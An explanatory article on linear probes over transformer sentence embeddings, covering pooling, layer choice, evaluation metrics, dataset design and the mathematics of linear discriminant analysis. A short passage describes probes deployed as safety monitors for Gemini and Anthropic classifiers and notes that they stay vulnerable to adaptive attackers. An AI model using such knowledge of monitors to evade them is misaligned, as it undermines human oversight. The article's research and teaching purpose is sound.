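# Detecting concepts in transformer sentence embeddings with linear probes trained on few examples

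## What a linear probe on a sentence vector tests

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal numbers to find out whether a property of a text can be read from those numbers. The property, or concept, might be profanity, the tense of a verb, or a request for help with a cyberattack. A set of labelled sentences defines the concept. For profanity, some sentences are labelled "profane" and others "neutral", and the probe has to separate the two groups. Its only input is the sentence vector, a list of numbers that the language model produces for each sentence.

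Some people train a probe because they want a detector that needs little compute, and they care only whether it catches, say, profane sentences. Others want to learn about the model that produced the vectors. An accuracy of 95% may be enough for a detector and still be weaker evidence about the model than it seems.

### From tokens to a sentence vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. At this stage "screw" has the same vector in "tighten the screw" and in "screw you". The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in the base version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes, for every token, a weighted mixture of information from other tokens in the text,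 and the weights depend on how well the tokens' vectors match. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step as

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

where h_l is the token's vector after layer l, a_l is the contribution of attention and f_l that of the feed-forward part. Each layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. The same equation opens the account of current large models in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026).

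Attention makes a token's vector depend on the surrounding text from the first layer on, which is what "contextual" means. To measure how strong this dependence is, Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors for the same word in different sentences, such as "dog" in a sentence about a dog running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get some bacon. The models were BERT, GPT-2 (an early OpenAI transformer) and ELMo (an older kind of network). In all three, a word's vectors in different sentences grew less alike in the higher layers. On average, even the best single fixed vector for a word would have accounted for less than 5% of the variation among its contextual vectors. This context dependence matters for detecting profanity because the same word can be an insult in one sentence and refer to a piece of hardware in another.

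A twelve-token sentence has twelve vectors at every layer, but the probe takes only one as input. The usual solution is to average them. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), a method for producing sentence vectors that are easy to compare, averages by default. It can also take the largest value in each coordinate, or use the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of the input.

### The formula and its geometry

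A linear probe gives each sentence vector x a score:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here d is the number of coordinates in the vector, w holds one weight per coordinate, and b is a constant. The probe labels the sentence profane if the score is above zero and neutral otherwise. Training sets w and b using labelled examples. Many methods can do this, including logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, and they all produce a formula of this form.

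In a two-coordinate example with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, a profane sentence at (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and a neutral one at (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.4 − 0.9 − 1 = −1.5. The points that score exactly zero form a straight line, and the probe labels points on one side profane and points on the other neutral. With three coordinates, the boundary is a plane. With the 768 coordinates of BERT's base version, it is a flat 767-dimensional surface called a hyperplane.

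The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, and b shifts the boundary without rotating it. Dividing the score by the length of w gives the sentence's distance from the boundary. Moving a sentence vector parallel to the boundary doesn't change its score, so the probe responds to only one of 768 independent directions. Because the probe is linear, averaging the scores of all the tokens gives the same number as scoring the average of the token vectors.

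### Measuring whether the probe works

A probe can do well on the sentences it was trained on by fitting accidental features of them, so researchers divide their labelled sentences into three sets. They fit w and b on the training set. They use the validation set to make the remaining choices, such as which layer to take the vectors from or how high a score must be for a sentence to count as profane. They use the test set only at the end, and the share of its sentences that the probe labels correctly is the held-out accuracy. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) go further than most in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They put no prompt in more than one set, and their test data differ in kind from the data they used to train the probes and choose the thresholds.

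Suppose a test set holds three profane and seven neutral sentences, and a probe scores them like this:

| True label | Scores |
|---|---|
| Profane | 2.1, 0.8, −0.4 |
| Neutral | 0.3, −0.2, −0.9, −1.1, −1.6, −2.0, −2.5 |

The probe flags the three sentences with scores above zero. Two of them are profane and one is a false alarm. It misses the profane sentence that scores −0.4. Eight of the ten labels are correct, but this 80% accuracy is only 10 percentage points higher than the 70% from labeling every sentence neutral.

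Macro F1 corrects for this. Each class has a precision (the share of sentences given the label that belong to the class) and a recall (the share of sentences in the class that are given the label). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. For the profane class, precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67. For the neutral class, both are 6/7, so F1 is 0.86. Macro F1 is the plain average of the class scores, here 0.76, so each class counts equally however few sentences it has. The rule that labels every sentence neutral scores 0.41.

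AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen profane sentence scores above a randomly chosen neutral one. The example has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and the profane sentence scores higher in 19 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.90; chance is 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.5 lets the probe catch the third profane sentence but adds a second false alarm. Accuracy stays at 80% and macro F1 rises to 0.79, while AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores has not changed. A high AUROC with a mediocre accuracy usually means that the direction is good but the threshold is in the wrong place.

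### Why the model stays frozen and the classifier simple

The language model's weights stay fixed while the probe trains, so the sentence vectors do not change. If training also adjusted the weights, it would move the vectors to separate profane sentences from neutral ones, and a good score would show only that the model can learn the distinction.

The words of a sentence generally contain the information that it is profane, and later layers can't add to that information, but they can make it easier to use. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this difference by printing a picture of a lion both as an image and as the raw code of the file. The code contains more information, but only the image would help someone standing near the lion. A sufficiently powerful classifier could extract a concept even from vectors that represent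 it in a form that is hard to use, but much of its success would then be due to the classifier rather than the vectors. A linear probe can only weight the coordinates and add them up, so if it labels new sentences correctly, the vectors must already largely separate sentences that have the concept from those that don't.

*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), cites an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a model has about a property. That seems right if the goal is to measure the amount of information. A linear probe tests something narrower, which is how easily that information can be extracted.

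Whether a linear probe counts as simple also depends on the number of training examples. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained linear probes on vectors of 2,048 coordinates, using 64 sentences for each probe, so each had 2,049 adjustable numbers. In that many dimensions, a plane can separate almost any 64 points under almost any labelling, including one decided by coin flips. Perfect accuracy on the training set is therefore no evidence that a probe has detected a concept, and the evidence has to come from held-out sentences.

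### How the method developed

Belinkov traces the approach to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Adi, Kermany and colleagues applied it to sentence vectors in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016). They used 200,000 Wikipedia sentences to test whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, the words in it and their order from its vector. They assumed that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode that property, at least not usefully.

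The simplest sentence vectors that Adi and colleagues tested were averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore word order. Yet a classifier given this average and the vectors of two words from the sentence could tell which word came first 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adi and colleagues suggested that this was because some words tend to precede others. A classifier could also predict sentence length from the average with 45% to 65% accuracy, whereas always choosing the most common length band would have scored about 20%. This was probably because averaging more words tends to produce a vector with a smaller norm. In both cases the classifier seems to have relied on something correlated with the property.

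Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, turned the idea into a standard set of ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences, 10,000 validation sentences and 10,000 test sentences. They designed the tasks to limit shortcuts. For example, in the task on the tense of the main verb, no target verb form occurs in both the training and the test sentences. Averaged word vectors still did very well on this task, which Conneau and colleagues explained by the fact that the main verb had the same tense as most other verbs in the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences.

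Alain and Bengio attached a probe to each layer of image classifiers and compared the probes' errors. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured, decreasing at nearly every step.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, focused on the probe's weights rather than its accuracy. A user collects pictures of, say, striped things (as few as 30 in some experiments) and trains a linear classifier to tell them from random pictures. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the "concept activation vector" for stripes. Kim and colleagues then tested separately whether slightly shifting the network's internal state along this vector raised its score for "zebra". Because a randomly chosen set of pictures also produces a vector, they repeated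 the training, typically 500 times, against different random pictures and kept only concepts whose effect was consistent.

Probes have since moved from research into products. The monitored model computes its vectors anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash does, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. Their best designs were more elaborate than a linear probe, and all of them remained vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a linear probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges on for closer inspection; the complete system adds about 1% to the computation. Labelled examples are still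 useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to detect harmful text with single neurons, which need no labels, and these usually did less well than trained classifiers.

### Four meanings of "encoded"

A probe's held-out accuracy is direct evidence only that the concept is linearly decodable from the sentence vector. When a probe succeeds, people tend to write that the model "encodes" the concept, but that word also covers at least three other claims.

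- The concept is linearly decodable: some linear classifier, given the sentence vectors, labels new sentences well.

- The concept has a direction of its own. This requires that the direction follow profanity itself and not anger, informality or short sentences, which often come along with it. Every trained probe has a weight vector, so the existence of a direction proves little.

- The concept accounts for much of the variation in the vectors. A probe can succeed without this. Imagine 768 coordinates, one of which is always 0.1 for profane sentences and −0.1 for neutral ones, while the other 767 vary independently with a variance of 1. If the classes are equally common, a probe can separate them perfectly using about a thousandth of one percent of the total variance.

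- The model uses the concept, in the sense that altering this part of the vector would alter what the model goes on to produce. Belinkov points out that the probe and the model are trained separately, and that the probe's score contains no reference to the model's own task. Information may sit in a vector, perfectly legible to a probe, and play no part in the output.

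## The labelled sentences and the vectors that go into the probe

The labelled sentences define the concept, so changing the labels changes what the probe tests. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) trained linear probes on vectors from seven open language models for 36,308 Reddit comments. Human annotators had labelled each comment with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. With these 28 categories, macro F1 was 0.36–0.40. It rose to 0.51–0.56 when the categories were merged into seven emotion families and to 0.62–0.65 when they were merged into four kinds of sentiment, although the comments and vectors stayed the same. Part of that rise comes from having fewer categories to confuse, but how readable "emotion" is in these vectors still depends on which distinctions count as emotion.

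### Annotated corpora, minimal pairs and generated contrast sets

An annotated corpus is a collection of existing texts that people have labelled. Its sentences resemble those a detector will process in use, but a random sample may contain very few examples of a rare concept, so researchers often search for candidates by keyword. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) uses a corpus of sentences from company reports and news articles, with 2,000 sentences for each of three topics (environmental, social and governance). The corpus's creators picked 500 of each 2,000 by keyword. Three experts then labelled every sentence using a shared rubric, because a keyword can appear in an unrelated sentence, such as "green" in a sentence about a traffic light.

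In such a corpus, the positive and negative sentences usually differ in vocabulary as well as in the concept. For governance, a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs labelled 85.6% of the sentences correctly. The best probe on a language model's vectors labelled 86.3% correctly, which is little evidence that it detected anything beyond vocabulary.

Minimal pairs remove most of these other differences. The two texts in a pair differ, as far as possible, only in whether the concept is present, as in "close the damn window" and "close the window". Hahn, Ruiter, Kleinbauer and Klakow used word pairs and sentence pairs in their 2021 study of profanity. Pairs are slow to write by hand, and they work better for concepts expressed in a few words than for concepts like narrative style.

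The choice of negatives can matter a great deal. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 17 concepts in three open models, mostly on passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The negatives for seven concepts were positive passages with the telltale words removed or replaced, while the other ten concepts used separate passages. The five hardest concepts all had rewritten negatives, and four of the five, including hedging and causation, had average AUROCs of about 0.4. The six easiest, all above 0.9, had separate passages as negatives.

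Agarwal concludes that the hard concepts are barely present in the vectors at the chosen layer. That may be right, but the choice of texts made some of the easy concepts easier to detect. The positive passages for bureaucratic language were US bills and the negatives were Yelp reviews, so a probe that only distinguished legislation from restaurant reviews would have done just as well. An AUROC of 0.4 is also suspicious, because it is worse than guessing. Pairs can cause this if one half lands in the training set and the other in the test set, because the probe has then learned the opposite label for an almost identical text. Keeping both halves of a pair in the same set avoids this.

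To build a generated contrast set, researchers have a language model write sentences with and without the concept. This produces thousands of examples with little effort and gives some control over topic and structure. But patterns in the model's writing can correlate with the labels, for instance if its ambitious characters always talk about milestones.

### A generated set for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy

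In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built generated sets for four abstract concepts. For each concept, they drafted a definition, had a language model write examples without seeing the draft, and labelled the examples themselves. This showed them features they relied on but had left out of the definition, so they revised each definition two or three times. They finally defined ambition as a character's wish to reach a goal, status or result through effort, skill or courage.

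To get sentence structures unrelated to any of the concepts, they next cut English books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into passages of one to three sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4o filtered out passages that were incoherent or not about people, which left 30,000 templates. For each template, they had GPT-4o write one example with the concept and one without it, keeping the order of subject and verb but changing the meaning. In one template, a Miss Anstice tells someone that she wants the girls to understand. GPT-4o's example with the concept of ambition is: "'I aim to reach a million followers this year,' announced Jake confidently." The example without it is: "'I need the followers to see this,' posted Sarah with certainty."

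GPT-4o did not always write what the prompt asked for, so Abdelwahab and colleagues had it relabel every example from the definition. The probes therefore test, in effect, for ambition as GPT-4o applies this definition. The researchers kept a pair only if its two labels differed, and dropped pairs containing giveaway words such as "ambition" or "aspire". The final sets contain 8,296 examples for investigation, 10,270 for democracy, 11,854 for ambition and 15,350 for envy. The GPT-4o classifier matched hand-assigned labels 92% to 98% of the time. For ambition and envy, however, the hand-labelled examples included only those on which four annotators largely agreed, so the classifier probably did worse on borderline cases.

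Abdelwahab and colleagues then trained a probe at every layer of seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The table gives held-out accuracy in percent for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 coordinates. The probe's input is the vector of the last token.

| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 | Layer 15, 80 components | Layer 15, 20 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
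| Ambition | 81 | 91 | 92 | 80 | 74 |
| Investigation | 83 | 90 | 92 | 79 | 61 |
| Democracy | 79 | 96 | 95 | 80 | 72 |
| Envy | 84 | 95 | 94 | 87 | 74 |

Accuracy starts near 50% at layer 0, the table of starting vectors, where the last token's vector contains no information about the rest of the sentence. It rises sharply after one layer of attention and is close to its maximum by the middle of the model.

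Probes did better on the mean of all token vectors than on the last token at most layers. For ambition, the mean reached 87% even at layer 0. That layer comes before any attention, so the mean there depends only on which tokens occur and how often. Vocabulary therefore accounts for most of the difference between ambitious examples and the others. The filter removed "ambition", but words like "milestone" remained. The test examples also came from the same generator as the training examples, so the probes may do less well on text written by people.

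### Shrinking the probe with PCA

The last two columns of the table come from a test of how small the probe can be. Abdelwahab and colleagues cut down its 4,096 weights with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The first component is the direction along which the vectors are most spread out. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping the first k components replaces each sentence vector x with k numbers:

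z = Vᵀ(x − m)

Here m is the mean vector, and the k columns of V are the components. A probe on z computes the score u·z + b, where u has only k weights. This score equals (Vu)·x plus a constant, so the probe is still linear in the original vector x, but its weight vector Vu has to be a combination of the k components. PCA does not use labels, and Abdelwahab and colleagues computed the components from the templates, which were not written for any of the four concepts.

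The paper reports that good accuracy needs fewer than 80 weights. Layer 32 supports this well, since accuracy with 80 components is 3 to 7 points below that of the full probe. At layer 15 the loss is 8 to 16 points, so a good part of each concept lies outside the 80 directions of greatest variation. PCA discards directions with little variance first, even if a concept is easy to read from them. At layer 1, the 80-component probe is sometimes more accurate than the full probe. For democracy it scores 88%, against 79% for the full probe, probably because the full probe fits chance patterns in the training set.

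Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained some probes on shuffled labels and others on vectors from random tokens. When tested on the real examples, both kinds scored about 50% at every layer of every model. This rules out some mistakes in the procedure. But a probe trained on noise has no way to predict real labels, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about what the real probes learned.

### One vector from many tokens

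Whether a token's vector makes a good input for the probe depends on which parts of the text the model uses to compute it. Encoders, such as BERT and its relatives, compute each token's vector from the whole text. Decoders, such as GPT, Llama and most current chat models, use only that token and the tokens before it.

BERT's input starts with a classification token, which has no meaning of its own. Its vector contains only the information about the sentence that attention carries to it, and BERT's original training used this vector to judge the input as a whole. A decoder's first token cannot represent the sentence because it cannot attend to the tokens after it. In Agarwal's tests, its vector gave an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance.

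In a decoder, only the last token can draw on the whole text. *Monkey Jump* (2026), a paper on adapting models to many tasks at once, compares linear classifiers on different token positions. At one layer, accuracy was 47–57% for the first token and 82–90% for a token near the end. But the model uses the last token's vector to predict the next token, and may drop details that don't help with that.

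Adding a question about a concept to the prompt can make the final position's vector more informative about that concept. Iyer and colleagues put each comment into a prompt that asked for its emotion and took the vector at the final position, where the model is about to answer. They clustered these vectors in a small Llama model and measured how well the clusters matched the emotion labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the question raised the best score from 0.11 to 0.17. Averaging over the comment's tokens in the same prompt gave 0.05. These results come from clustering in one model, and a probe can detect a concept that clustering misses, but they show that choosing a vector includes choosing the wording around the sentence.

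The mean draws on every token equally and discards which token contributed what. Its weakness is dilution. Suppose a probe gives the token of a swear word a score of 10 and every other token a score of −1. The score of the mean vector, ignoring the constant b, is the average of these:

| Tokens in the sentence | Score of the mean vector | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (10 − 4)/5 = 1.2 | profane |
| 12 | (10 − 11)/12 = −0.08 | neutral |
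| 40 | (10 − 39)/40 = −0.73 | neutral |

In a real model the effect is milder, because attention spreads traces of the swear word to other tokens' vectors.

Abdelwahab and colleagues observed dilution in stories of 32 sentences, of which only two contained the concept. They ran the probe after every word, once on the vector of the latest token and once on the mean of all vectors so far. On average over 50 stories, the latest-token score for ambition rose above the threshold in the ambitious sentences and fell afterwards. The running-mean score did not show this pattern. They take this as a sign that detecting the concept requires more than a bag of words. The result may only show that a whole story is too much text to average over, since the mean of the current sentence alone might have worked.

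Dilution is also less of a problem when the concept fills much of the text. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a running mean to watch for harmful content as a model wrote out its reasoning. Its detector, which combines many layers, still caught more harmful cases than a purpose-built detector.

Taking the largest value in each coordinate avoids dilution, because a single token can set the value. But the resulting vector mixes coordinates from different tokens, and one odd token can distort it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the last token worked better than the maximum for truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models. Hazenoot and colleagues got their best results with the maximum for social topics and with the last token for environmental topics.

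For most concepts, the choice between the last token and the mean seems to matter little. In Agarwal's comparison, the average AUROC was 0.770 for the mean and 0.764 for the last token, with the last token ahead on Llama and behind on Mistral. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that the mean had no advantage and gave less stable results with classifiers trained on 64 PCA components. Agarwal's averages include concepts that are easy or hopeless to detect under almost any rule. On concepts of moderate difficulty, such as toxicity, Agarwal's best rule beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11.

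### General language model or trained sentence encoder

A general language model learns by predicting missing or upcoming tokens. A sentence encoder such as Sentence-BERT is trained further to move the vectors of sentences with similar meanings closer together and those of unrelated sentences further apart. The vector it produces for a sentence is meant to represent all of it, so it is a convenient input for a probe.

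This training can also weaken the difference a probe needs to detect. "That was a damn good film" and "that was a very good film" mean nearly the same thing, so an encoder trained on paraphrases may place them close together. That would be useful for search but would make profanity harder to detect with a probe. How much of the difference survives depends on the training pairs, so it has to be tested for each encoder.

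Hazenoot and colleagues compared four general models with Qwen-3-Embedding-8B, an encoder trained to produce text vectors. On environmental topics, the best probe on a general model was 95.1% accurate and the classifier on the encoder's vectors 94.3%. The figures were 92.2% and 92.5% on social topics, and 86.3% and 83.6% on governance. The encoder had a slightly higher AUROC on governance, 0.918 against at most 0.913, so its lower accuracy there comes from the threshold rather than the direction. The comparison also favours the general models because their probes combined nearly all layers, while the encoder's classifier used a single output vector. On this evidence, the two kinds of model are about equal for topics. The result could be different for a concept like profanity, which concerns wording more than meaning.

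### Which layer to read

Researchers usually expect the middle layers of a decoder to work best. Early layers mostly reflect individual words and grammar, middle layers represent more abstract properties of the text, and the last layers shift towards predicting the next token. Jiao and colleagues' results on harmful content fit this account. They trained a linear probe on the mean vector at each layer of Qwen3-4B and averaged F1 over seven collections of harmful and harmless prompts and responses. The average peaked at about 79% in the middle layers, which was higher than in the last layer but about four points below a version of the model that its developers had fine-tuned for the task.

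A middle layer can work well enough even if it isn't the best one. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer 44% of the way through each model before testing ten depths. In every model, the chosen layer's AUROC, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best.

Iyer and colleagues, however, found that clusters matched emotion labels best late in all seven of their decoders, between 76% and 94% of the way through. This may be because they prompted the model to name the emotion. The next token to be predicted was then the concept itself, so the last layers did not have to shift from representing the concept to predicting something else.

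For encoders, the best layer depends heavily on how the token vectors are combined. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained linear and small nonlinear probes at every layer of 25 models. The best layer fell in the last third of the model in 67% of cases with the classification token, and in the first third in 61% of cases with the mean of the token vectors. This makes sense because the classification token needs several rounds of attention to gather information, while the mean combines word-level evidence in one step. However, they used the plain mean only on classification tasks, so some of the contrast may come from the tasks.

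In sentence encoders, the best layer also depended on which vector was used. With the classification token or the last token, it tended to be at or near the end, as expected for models trained to produce a useful final output. With the mean of the token vectors, one family of encoders did best at an early layer in 11 of 12 classification runs. Batra and colleagues tested decoders only on multiple-choice questions, so they did not test the middle-layer pattern for harmful content.

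The best layer can also change with the concept, even when everything else stays fixed. Abdelwahab and colleagues looked for the layer of Llama-3-8B that best tracked each concept through the stories, and chose layer 7 for democracy, 10 for envy, 13 for ambition and 31 for investigation. With only 50 stories per concept, the exact layers are unreliable, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a spread from 7 to 31. A concept is easy to read after the model has computed it and before later layers overwrite it, and the layers where this happens depend on the concept, the prompt and the model's training.

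The layer is therefore a modelling decision, like the choice of token. A researcher can fix it beforehand, as Sadeghi and Becker did, or choose it on the validation set, but picking the layer with the highest test score would inflate the result. Jiao and colleagues combined the layers instead. They kept the coordinates with the largest probe weights at each layer, gave more weight to layers whose probes did well on validation data, and joined them into one input. This raised F1 by about eight points over single-layer probes. But the final classifier was a small neural network, so the gain shows how much information the layers contain together, not whether a linear probe could use it.

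## How linear discriminant analysis draws the boundary

Training a linear probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) computes both with a formula that uses the mean vector of the profane sentences, the mean vector of the neutral ones, and a matrix that describes how sentences vary around their class mean.

### From two Gaussian classes to a weighted sum

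LDA assumes that the vectors in each class form a Gaussian cloud, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, which is densest at the class mean and thins out in every direction. The neutral class has mean m₀ and the profane class m₁. LDA also assumes that both clouds have the same size, shape and orientation, which the within-class covariance matrix S describes. The diagonal of S holds the variance of each coordinate around the class mean. The other entries hold the covariances between pairs of coordinates, which are positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

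At a point x, the density of a class with mean m is proportional to exp(−½D²), where

D² = (x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m)

D is the Mahalanobis distance from x to the mean. It measures distance relative to spread, so a step in a direction in which the class varies a lot counts for less than a step of the same length in a direction in which it hardly varies. Let D₀ and D₁ be the distances from x to the two means, and p₀ and p₁ the shares of neutral and profane sentences. Bayes' rule then gives the log odds that the sentence is profane:

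log odds = ½D₀² − ½D₁² + log(p₁/p₀)

Multiplying out the two squared distances produces the term xᵀS⁻¹x in each. Because the classes share S, the two copies cancel. Everything left is either proportional to x or constant, so the log odds equal w·x + b, with

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

b = −½(m₁ + m₀)·w + log(p₁/p₀)

If the assumption holds and the means and S are known exactly, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, makes fewer errors. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the squared terms would not cancel and the best boundary would be curved. That version, called quadratic discriminant analysis, is not a linear probe.

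The first part of b puts the boundary through the midpoint between the two means. The second part moves it towards the rarer class. If one sentence in ten is profane, log(p₁/p₀) is about −2.2, so a sentence needs stronger evidence before the probe flags it. A probe trained on equal numbers of profane and neutral sentences will raise too many false alarms on ordinary text, where profanity is rarer. Correcting b fixes this and leaves the AUROC the same.

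### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example, the vectors for neutral sentences are centred on (0, 0) and those for profane sentences on (2, 0). The two classes are equally common. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

A difference-in-means probe uses m₁ − m₀ = (2, 0) as its weights, so the second coordinate has no effect. The boundary is at x₁ = 1, one standard deviation from each mean, so the probe labels 84% of sentences correctly.

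For LDA, S has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Its inverse has rows (2.78, −2.22) and (−2.22, 2.78), which gives w = (5.56, −4.44) and b = −5.56. Dividing w and b by 5.56 doesn't move the boundary, and it simplifies the rule to labeling a sentence profane if x₁ − 0.8x₂ is greater than 1. On this combined score, the class means are still 2 apart, but the standard deviation within each class has dropped from 1 to 0.6.

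| Probe | Weights | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (2, 0) | 84% | 0.92 |
| LDA | (5.56, −4.44) | 95% | 0.99 |

LDA does better than the difference-in-means probe because it uses the second coordinate to predict the noise in the first. Consider a neutral sentence at (1.3, 1.5). The difference-in-means probe flags it as profane because 1.3 is above 1. But a sentence with 1.5 on the second coordinate should have about 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 on the first if it is neutral, and about 3.2 if it is profane. The observed 1.3 is close to the neutral value, and LDA gives the sentence a score of −5.0, or odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of neutral.

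### Fisher's criterion

Ronald Fisher, the statistician who introduced the method in 1936, did not assume Gaussian classes. He looked for the weights that put the average scores of the two classes far apart relative to the spread of scores within each class:

J(w) = [w·(m₁ − m₀)]² / (wᵀSw)

The numerator is the squared gap between the two average scores, and the denominator is the variance of the score within a class. Substituting u = S^½w turns the criterion into (u·v)²/(u·u), where v = S^(−½)(m₁ − m₀). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when u points along v. Converting back to w gives S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), the same direction as before. In the example, J is 4 for the difference in means and 11.1 for LDA.

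So the LDA direction is the best one by Fisher's measure, J, whatever the shape of the class distributions. Turning J into an error rate still requires the Gaussian assumption. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) call the square root of J the signal-to-noise ratio, s, and use the textbook result that AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. This formula requires only that the scores be Gaussian within each class. That is a weaker condition than Gaussian vectors, because each score is a sum over thousands of coordinates and such sums tend towards a bell curve. The scores were largely Gaussian in the language-model data that Ying and colleagues checked.

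### Why the weights are not a picture of the concept

In the worked example, neutral and profane sentences have the same distribution on the second coordinate, so that coordinate alone carries no information about profanity. LDA still gives it a weight 80% as large as the first coordinate's, so the weights are not a reliable guide to where the model stores information about profanity.

This problem was already familiar in brain research, where people train linear classifiers on recordings from many electrodes. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, constructed a case in which LDA gives twice as much weight to a channel with no class difference as to the channel that has one. Using both channels raised the correlation between the score and the class labels from 0.83 to 0.92, so the large weight was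 useful. In their simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus the patient's heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so both get equally large weights. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Similarly, suppose one coordinate of a sentence vector rises with both profanity and anger, and another rises only with anger. A good profanity probe subtracts the second from the first. The negative weight on the second coordinate only corrects for anger in the first, but it might be mistaken for evidence that the model represents profane sentences as calm.

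The opposite error is possible too. If the profane mean in the example moves to (2, 1.6) and everything else stays the same, the classes differ clearly on the second coordinate, but LDA's weights become (5.56 × 0.36, 0) = (2, 0). The second coordinate gets no weight because the difference on it is exactly what the first coordinate predicts.

Multiplying the weights by S undoes the correction. Since w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), the product Sw is the mean difference, which is (2, 0) in the original example. Haufe and colleagues call this vector the activation pattern and call the weights a filter. Their general formula uses the covariance of all the data rather than the covariance within classes, but for two-class LDA both give the same direction. Each entry of the pattern is proportional to the covariance between a coordinate and the probe's score. LDA has little need for this calculation because the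 mean difference is already known. The calculation is more useful for logistic regression, whose training produces only weights.

### Difference in means and the mass-mean probe

The difference-in-means probe is LDA with a spherical covariance, meaning that every coordinate has the same variance and no two are correlated. S is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so S⁻¹ changes only the length of the mean difference. If the true covariance is not spherical, the probe can lose accuracy, as it did in the example. However, it does not require estimating a covariance matrix, which helps when labelled examples are scarce.

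Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, popularized this probe under the name "mass-mean probe". They trained probes on vectors from Meta's Llama 2 models for simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They objected that logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction whenever the vectors also vary with another feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it. The mean difference does not tilt as long as the other feature is equally common among true and false statements.

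They used two versions of the probe. In the version they tested on new statements from the training dataset, they multiplied the mean difference by S⁻¹, which makes it LDA. They describe this step as whitening, a change of coordinates after which the data are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in every direction. LDA is a difference-in-means probe in the whitened space. In the worked example, whitening turns two elongated clouds with means 2 apart into two round ones with means 3.33 apart.

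On other datasets they used the plain mean difference. This makes sense because LDA's correction relies on the correlations in the training data, which may not hold in new data. In the example, suppose the correlation between the coordinates is 0.8 in the training sentences but 0 in new ones. Subtracting 0.8x₂ then adds noise instead of removing it. LDA's accuracy on the new sentences falls to 78%, while the difference-in-means probe stays at 84%. If the correlation in the new sentences is −0.8, LDA's accuracy falls to 72%.

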